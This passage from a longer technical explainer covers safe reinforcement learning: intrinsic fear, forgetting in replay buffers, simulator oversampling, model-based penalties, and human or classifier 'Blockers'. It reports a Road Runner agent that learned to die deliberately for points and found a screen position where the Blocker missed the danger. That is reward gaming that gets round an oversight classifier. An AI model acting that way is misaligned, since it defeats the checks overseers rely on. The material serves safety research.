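Drawing half of each batch from each store also means that the danger model's output isn't the true risk. Suppose the delivery robot has made 1,000 trips past the stairs, with ten falls, and 9,000 trips by the long route. The fear radius covers only the top of the stairs, and the designer also puts the states from successful trips into the safe store. The danger store then holds ten records, all of the top of the stairs, while the safe store holds about 140,000, of which 990 are of that state. Batches therefore include the top of the stairs about 140 times as often from the danger store as from the safe one, so the danger model gives it a value of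 about 0.99, although the true risk is 1%.

The robot therefore loses almost the full fear factor each time it passes the stairs, and a fear factor of 10 is enough to keep it on the long route. An ordinary penalty would have to exceed 980 to have the same effect. However, the fear factor is harder for a designer to convert into an accepted level of risk than a one-off penalty is.

### The limit on lost reward

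Because fear changes the reward, it may also change which policy is best. The 2018 revision of the paper gives a bound on the resulting loss. If an optimal policy for the original reward spends at most a fraction ε of its steps in danger states, the policy that is optimal with fear earns at most λε less per step, on average.

In the proof, the fear penalty takes at most λ from the original policy's reward on a share ε of its steps, so it lowers that policy's average reward by at most λε. The policy that is optimal with the penalty must do at least as well under it, and removing the penalty cannot lower that policy's average reward.

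With a fear factor of 40 and one step in 10,000 in danger, the loss is at most 0.004 points per step. The bound is much weaker if good policies must go near the danger. If the robot's long route is closed, one step in five is at the top of the stairs. With a fear factor of 10, the bound then allows a loss of 2 points per step, while the short route earns only about 3. Lipton and colleagues accept that some tasks are like this, such as one with a pot of gold at the edge of a cliff. They intend their method for catastrophes that good policies stay well away from.

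The bound also assumes a fixed danger model. If the model keeps learning, the bound needs an extra term that grows with how much the states the agent visits change between updates. The guarantee is therefore weakest while the policy is changing, which is also when forgetting is most likely.

### What intrinsic fear achieved

On *Adventure Seeker*, with a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also trained the ordinary DQN more often on its catastrophes, but this didn't help. They conclude that the agent needs the wider danger zone. Repeating the final step corrects the estimate for that step, but the agent also needs accurate estimates for earlier steps.

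The fear radius mattered a lot in Cart-Pole. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed many times. In the unsuccessful runs, the danger model gave a warning for exactly the five moves before each failure, too late to save the pole. In the better runs, the model often output values between 0.1 and 0.5, which probably gave the agent more information about how close the danger was. Lipton and colleagues settled on a radius of 20.

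Lipton and colleagues also tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. Intrinsic fear raised the reward in all three, but in *Seaquest*, where the player shoots fish from under water and must surface for oxygen, the agent lost lives at about the same rate as the ordinary DQN. They suggest that it may have learned to trade lives for points. If so, remembering a danger isn't enough to make an agent avoid it, because the reward can still outweigh the penalty. With their fear factor of 0.5 and radius of 5, an accurate danger model would subtract only about 3 points in the approach to each lost life.

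*Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) tested intrinsic fear on six simulated robot tasks. When the robot had to reach a goal among fixed traps, it failed 14% as often during training with intrinsic fear as with PPO, but earned the lowest reward of any method. Hsu and colleagues think it learned to treat every state near a past failure as certain to fail. Among moving traps, it failed 70% as often with intrinsic fear as with PPO, and 15% as often when PPO had an automatically adjusted penalty. Their version of intrinsic fear used a different underlying learning algorithm from PPO, which may explain part of these differences.

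### Keeping old failures in the data

Many learners, including the DQN, train on random batches from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. When the buffer is full, each new step replaces the oldest one, so the buffer delays forgetting only until the last failure is replaced. If the buffer instead keeps every step, the failures remain but appear in fewer and fewer batches. If an agent fell 100 times early on and has since stored 10 million steps, only about one in 3,125 batches of 32 steps contains a fall.

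Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the delay before forgetting with a simulated car that learned four kinds of parking in turn, for 500,000 steps each. An algorithm with a million-step buffer kept its skill at the first kind until about step 1.25 million, when new data had replaced half of its records of that task. The same mechanism applies to catastrophes, although this experiment only changed the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023) reports that the performance of a DQN with a buffer of the same size collapsed at around 4 million steps, and attributes this to the loss of its records of failure.

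Even an unlimited replay buffer doesn't always prevent forgetting. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), an agent learned four gridworld tasks in turn and kept all its experience. It still scored about 0.94 on a task with a gap in a strip of lava, but only 0.25 to 0.51 on another task.

Designers can also choose which experiences to keep. In *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, Isele and Cosgun (2018) compared four rules for filling a long-term store. Matching the overall distribution of past experience was the most reliable rule. Covering as many different states as possible worked better when the tasks with the least training mattered most. Rare catastrophes seem closer to this second case, since a store that matches the overall distribution would hold very few of them.

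Several later systems keep failures in a separate store, as intrinsic fear does. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) recommends this because a learner easily forgets its few unsafe examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) samples from two stores at a fixed ratio for a simulated four-legged robot. Its danger model predicts whether the robot will fall within a set number of steps, and the program uses the model to correct the robot's actions directly. Looking further ahead caught more of the falls that develop slowly, but made the model harder to train and sometimes too cautious, much like a wider fear radius.

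Agents can repeat violations because they underestimate a danger, even if they haven't forgotten it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) shows that learners with a separate safety cost tend to underestimate that cost. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 9 on average, so a learner that picks the action with the lower estimate expects too little cost. Gao and colleagues added an extra cost in states that resemble stored unsafe ones, which greatly reduced violations. But the stored states come from the previous version of the policy, so they may not protect against a danger the agent last met long ago.

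### Learners that discard their data

On-policy methods such as PPO train only on data from the current policy and then discard it, so they have no old failures to replay. In Nolle and colleagues' parking tests, PPO lost its earlier skill as soon as the task changed. When they mixed all four tasks throughout training, PPO learned each about as well as it did when trained on that task alone, so the network had enough capacity for all four. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks reduced the average drop in success rate on those tasks only from about 90 percentage points to 76.

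*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found a conflict between remembering and safety. Current safe-learning methods tended to forget a lot when conditions changed, while methods designed to prevent forgetting had higher safety costs. Adding replay to PPO gave the lowest final reward. A method that combined a safety cost with protection for important weights had the lowest safety costs and the second-lowest forgetting, but lost some reward.

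*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that on-policy reinforcement learning damaged a language model's existing abilities much less than training on example answers did. Forgetting closely followed how far the model's output probabilities had moved from their original values, and reinforcement learning moved them less. But *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that staying close to the old policy limits forgetting when the model does so on the old task's inputs. Staying close on the new task's inputs helps only if those inputs resemble the old ones. By the same reasoning, a delivery robot that retrains in the corridors could keep its behaviour there almost unchanged and still change what it does at the top of the stairs.

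## Learning to avoid a catastrophe without causing it

An agent that learns only from its own actions has to cause a catastrophe before it can learn to avoid one, and may have to cause another if it forgets. A designer can prevent some of these failures by supplying the penalty through a simulator, a model that the agent builds of its surroundings, a person who stops the action in time, or records of failures elsewhere. Each of these requires some knowledge that the agent would otherwise have gained by failing.

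### Making failures common in a simulator

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple protocol for training in simulation. The agent acts in a simulator while a person watches, and it moves to the real environment once the person judges that it is ready. Failures in the simulator do no harm, but if the simulator is realistic, catastrophes are as rare there as in reality, so the agent may train for a very long time before it encounters one.

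The designer can make the simulated catastrophe more frequent and correct for the difference with weights, a technique called importance sampling. *FIRE* (2022) uses it in computer networks, where a learner decides where to run a service and where to keep backups in case a server fails. Suppose a failure has a true probability of ε and the simulator produces it with probability q. The learner multiplies each update by

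ε/q after a failure

(1 − ε)/(1 − q) otherwise

In a hypothetical example, the last step of the delivery robot's short route has a true fall risk of 1% and a fall carries a penalty of 1,000, but the simulator makes half of the trips end in a fall.

| Outcome | Share of simulated trips | Reward | Weight | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 50% | −1,001 | 0.02 | −10.01 |
| Delivery | 50% | 19 | 1.98 | 18.81 |

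The contributions add up to 8.8, the true average. Without the weights, the average would be −491, and the robot would avoid the stairs as if they were fifty times as dangerous as they are.

Oversampling also makes the estimate less noisy. With ordinary trips, the robot had to take the short route about 257,000 times to compare it reliably with the long one. When half the trips end in a fall, about 21,000 simulated trips give the same precision. The reduction can be much larger for rarer events. Suppose a fall requires a wet floor, a worn wheel and a late turn, which occur independently with a probability of 1% each. A fall then happens once in a million trips. If the simulator raises each probability to 50%, one trip in eight ends in a fall, and each fall has a weight of 0.02³, or 0.000008.

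The designer still has to know the true probability. If the real risk is 1% but the designer enters 0.5%, the weighted average for the last step is 13.9. The short route then appears to be worth 9.9 points and the long one 5, so the robot takes the stairs even after thousands of simulated falls.

The designer must also know which events to make common. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, automate the search for these events by treating the environment as an opponent that learns to cause failures. Their method then reweights the results, and it needed orders of magnitude fewer samples to estimate failure probabilities than the methods they compared it with. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) also trains an opponent, which earns a high return when it finds a rare failure.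 Both methods test a fixed policy, so they could help a designer decide whether an agent is ready to leave the simulator. But the opponent can use only events that the simulator includes, so it won't find a catastrophe that depends on an event the designer left out.

### Penalising imagined failures

Where no simulator exists, the agent can learn one from its own experience. Thomas and colleagues do this in Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), which adds a penalty for failure to an existing algorithm called MBPO. It works as follows:

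1. The agent collects its first data with random actions. After that, it runs real episodes with its current policy and stores every step.
2. Several neural networks learn from the stored steps to predict the next state and reward. They start from different random weights, so they tend to disagree where the data are thin.
3. The program recalculates the penalty C from the smallest and largest rewards so far, using the threshold described earlier.
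4. It picks real states from the store and imagines what would happen over the next 10 steps under the current policy. A randomly chosen network makes each prediction.
5. It checks each imagined state against the engineer's definition of failure. If the imagined robot has fallen, the learner uses −C/(1−γ) as the value of that state.
6. The learner updates its value function and policy on batches in which 10% of the steps are real and 90% are imagined.

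The imagined sequences are short because errors build up as each prediction becomes the input to the next. Starting from real states also keeps the predictions close to the data. Ten steps are enough if the robot falls soon after it loses control.

With SMBPO, the agent can learn from a near miss even before its first fall. If a hopper tips forward and recovers, SMBPO can simulate slightly different actions from the tipped position, some of which end in a fall. The penalty then lowers the value of tipping that far.

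Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on a simulated hopper, ant and humanoid, which had to stay upright, and on a running "cheetah" that must not touch the ground with its head. They ran each algorithm five times per task. Four of the competing methods had no model and learned to estimate the risk of each action from real violations. One switched to a recovery policy when the risk was high, another rejected risky actions, and the other two adjusted a penalty or constraint on the estimated risk. SMBPO earned similar or higher returns than these methods with a fraction of their violations.

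Thomas and colleagues also ran MBPO without the penalty, both with and without the usual survival bonus. They report that MBPO learned about as efficiently as SMBPO but had more violations. But the model probably accounts for part of SMBPO's advantage over the other four methods. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) compared MBPO and SMBPO with model-free learners and found that both model-based methods had fewer violations over the whole of training, which the paper attributes to the smaller amount of real experience they needed.

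SMBPO reduced violations but did not eliminate them. Its first data come from random actions, so a robot can fall before the model has learned anything useful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) reran SMBPO on the same four tasks and also recorded a few violations.

Thomas and colleagues also tried fixed values of C. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower progress on the task. The size of the penalty can therefore affect a learner with a model before its first real fall, as soon as the model can predict one, whereas it has no effect on a learner without a model until that learner falls.

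### Errors near the point of failure

A learned model is likely to be least accurate near failures, because a careful agent rarely visits those states. If the delivery robot has passed the stairs 50 times without slipping, a model trained on those trips will predict that the next one will go well too. The robot then never falls in the model's simulated trips, so the learner never applies the penalty. A model may be able to predict when a hopper will fall, because the fall follows from the same physics as the hops, but it can't learn about a random slip from data that contains none.

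Thomas and colleagues outline how to extend their theory to random outcomes but don't test the extension. It gives a usable penalty only if dangerous actions lead to a quick failure with a probability clearly above the risk the designer tolerates, so it doesn't cover actions that are only slightly too risky.

The tested algorithm is also less cautious than the theory requires. The proof uses the worst next state that the model allows, but the algorithm averages over the networks' predictions. Thomas and colleagues found that this worked better, probably because planning for the worst case discouraged exploration.

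Averaging can hide a danger, however. Suppose nine of ten networks predict that a robot will stop 10 centimetres before the edge of the stairs, and the tenth predicts that it will go 20 centimetres past it. The average prediction, 7 centimetres before the edge, looks safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the policy to keep within its cost limit under every model in a set of plausible ones. In two simulated tasks, this method stayed within the limit throughout training, while a version that used only the average model exceeded it in both.

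Their guarantee requires at least one of the sampled models to be close to the truth. The proof can require a very large number of models, although far fewer were enough in practice. The method also requires some initial knowledge of how the system moves and at least one policy that is safe under every model initially considered possible. Vignola and colleagues point out that without such knowledge nobody can certify any policy as safe.

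Even rough prior knowledge can make training much safer. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) added an inaccurate model, specified in advance, to a set of learned models, and violations during training fell about tenfold with no loss of reward.

Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, tried to reach zero violations, starting from a policy that was safe but achieved almost nothing. Their algorithm, CRABS, learns a boundary around a region of states that includes the starting state and excludes every failure state. Every network in the model must also predict that, from anywhere in the region, the current policy will keep the agent inside it. The agent explores with slightly random actions, first checking that each one would keep it inside the region. If none of the actions it samples would, it uses the safe policy. The new data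 make the model more accurate, which allows the algorithm to enlarge the region.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart. In three of them, the best policy had to operate close to failure. Any violation would have brought a penalty of 30 and ended the episode, but CRABS had none in any of its four runs per task. The other methods typically had hundreds.

Luo and Ma deliberately chose these small systems, with only two to four state variables, because a model of a larger system needs much more data before it can predict far enough ahead. The networks' agreement only approximates the true range of possible outcomes, so zero violations in these tests don't guarantee zero elsewhere.

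### A person who blocks the action

A person who sees the danger coming can block a catastrophic action and still penalize the agent for trying it. In an example from Abel and colleagues, an agent in a gridworld tries to step into lava. The person withholds the action from the environment, tells the agent it is still on the same square, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent isn't told about the intervention, so it learns as if the step itself had produced that reward.

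The person's judgement doesn't have to be exact. Suppose their estimate of each action's value is off by at most 5 points. If they block only the actions that look more than 10 points worse than the best one, they never block the best action, and the agent never takes one more than 20 points worse. This rule works better for an obvious catastrophe than for a small risk. With a penalty of 2,000 and a 1% risk of falling, the delivery robot's last step past the stairs is only 2.2 points worse than turning back, so a person using the rule might well allow it.

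Nobody can watch an agent for millions of steps, so *Trial without Error* trains a classifier, the "Blocker", to take over from a human overseer. The overseer watched an agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about 4.5 hours and blocked every catastrophic action, and the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions. The researchers set its threshold low, so that it would sometimes block a safe action but rarely miss a dangerous one. The agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours under the Blocker, at full speed, and still received a penalty for each blocked attempt.

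In *Pong*, the agent caused a catastrophe if it moved its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in *Space Invaders* if it shot its own defensive barriers. The blocked agents caused no catastrophes in either game and still learned to play well. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. Agents that received the penalty but were not blocked caused far fewer, but their catastrophe rate didn't appear to be approaching zero. They also scored lower than the blocked agents.

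The comparison is less fair in *Space Invaders* because the learner clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so the penalty could not outweigh the points. In *Pong*, the cause was the forgetting described earlier, which also affected the blocked agent, so the Blocker had to stay in place permanently.

*Road Runner* was harder. The player is a bird chased by a coyote, and the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Blocking reduced deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. The agent had an incentive to die, because dying at the right moment let it repeat the first level, where it earned more points than on the second.

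An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and letting the coyote catch it there. The Blocker apparently didn't recognise the danger in this unusual position. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in its training labels, and the retrained version let through a twentieth as many deaths. When the reward favours a catastrophe, as it did here, ordinary exploration acts as a search for the Blocker's mistakes. The penalty for attempts doesn't help, because the agent receives it only when the Blocker catches the attempt.

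The paper estimates the human labour as

time per observation × observations per catastrophic attempt × attempts needed to train the Blocker

For *Pong*, the human's time came to 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts, or a little over four hours. The number of observations per attempt was low because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. It rose to about 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them. With an agent that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms where the player can fall off ledges, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room, and watching it would take at least a year.

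These estimates depend on the methods of 2017, and a learner that needs fewer examples would reduce them. But an agent that learns faster can also increase the labour, because it soon stops attempting the catastrophes that the Blocker needs as training examples. The paper suggests using agents that seek out catastrophes while a person is watching.

The person also needs enough time to act. In all three games, a player could still avoid the catastrophe at the last moment. At the top of the stairs, the person would have to stop the robot before its last step, because once it slips there is no action left to block. The person's judgment, rather than the size of the penalty, would therefore determine whether a 1% risk is acceptable.

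### Failures that other systems have recorded

A company with many robots, or with records from an earlier version, may already have examples of the catastrophe. Using them causes no new harm, although the original catastrophes did. Zhang and Guo train a classifier on such examples, which the designer can supply in advance or the agent can collect early in training. The classifier learns to distinguish steps in episodes that ended in failure from steps picked at random from all episodes. If its output is F, the estimated risk is F/(1 − F). The algorithm subtracts a multiple of this risk from the reward at every step and ends the episode when the risk gets too high.

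Suppose the records contain 1,000 trips past the stairs, ten of which ended in a fall. The classifier's output for the top of the stairs should be about 0.0099, which gives a risk of 1%. The danger model used in intrinsic fear would give a much higher value, because half its training examples come from the store of failures. Zhang and Guo's formula works only if the examples appear in their true proportions. A collection of accident reports, which leaves out most safe trips, would make the stairs look far too dangerous.

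Records of past episodes may also be less useful than they seem. Luo and Ma gave two competing methods 40,000 recorded steps from both safe and unsafe episodes, and didn't count the violations in those records against them. In three of the four tasks, the two methods still had about as many new violations as an ordinary learner with no records. In the fourth, one of them had more than any other method. This is probably because the records show where earlier policies failed, and a new policy may fail somewhere else.

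### Starting from a cautious policy

The strongest recent results come from combining several of these sources of knowledge. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and lets the agent depart from it within a cost budget. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. For example, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the agent may take an action with an estimated future cost of 3 but not one of 5.

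The agent trains in a learned model, where an episode ends when the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have gone on to earn. This is a form of early termination, but the program calculates the termination reward, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the takeover only when it can safely earn more by itself.

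Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. In five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within its cost limit throughout. Vignola and colleagues trained a similar car in three runs, starting from recorded drives of the real vehicle. It also improved while staying within its limit, whereas a version that used an average estimate of the cost had higher costs during training.

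The cars could touch a tyre and still stay within these limits, because both methods limit the expected total cost of an episode. Vignola and colleagues measured cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a light touch added little cost. This may be a sensible measure for a model car, but a designer who wants no collisions would need a stricter constraint. Both groups name constraints on individual states as future work, along with learning in a single continuous run without resets.

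Yun and colleagues obtain a stricter guarantee by assuming that the designer knows the system's exact equations of motion. They first train a backup policy to bring the system quickly into a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. Before each action, the program predicts where the backup policy would take the system and, if necessary, changes the action so that a safe return remains possible. The backup policy can be an ordinary neural network with no guarantee of its own, because the program checks its predicted path every time. The method kept a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables safe in every test. On a real quadrotor, the guarantee would depend on how well the equations described the motors, the wind and the load.

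Avoiding failures during training can also make an agent worse at its task. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) tested SafeDreamer, an earlier method that learns a model and aims for almost no violations. SafeDreamer had very few violations, but it earned much less reward and failed to learn some tasks with four-legged robots at all. Tightening an explicit constraint didn't work either. A version of PPO with a cost limit of 2 did worse on both reward and safety than the same algorithm with a limit of 25.

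Training a cautious starting policy may itself cause failures. *SPoRt* (2025) limits how far a new policy may depart from a safe one, but the researchers trained the safe policy with an ordinary algorithm, which caused several violations. They note that these violations don't affect their results, which concern only the finished policy, and that safer training methods exist. Such violations do no harm in a simulator, but if a designer trained the first policy this way on a real robot, the robot would still have to fall before the safer method could begin.
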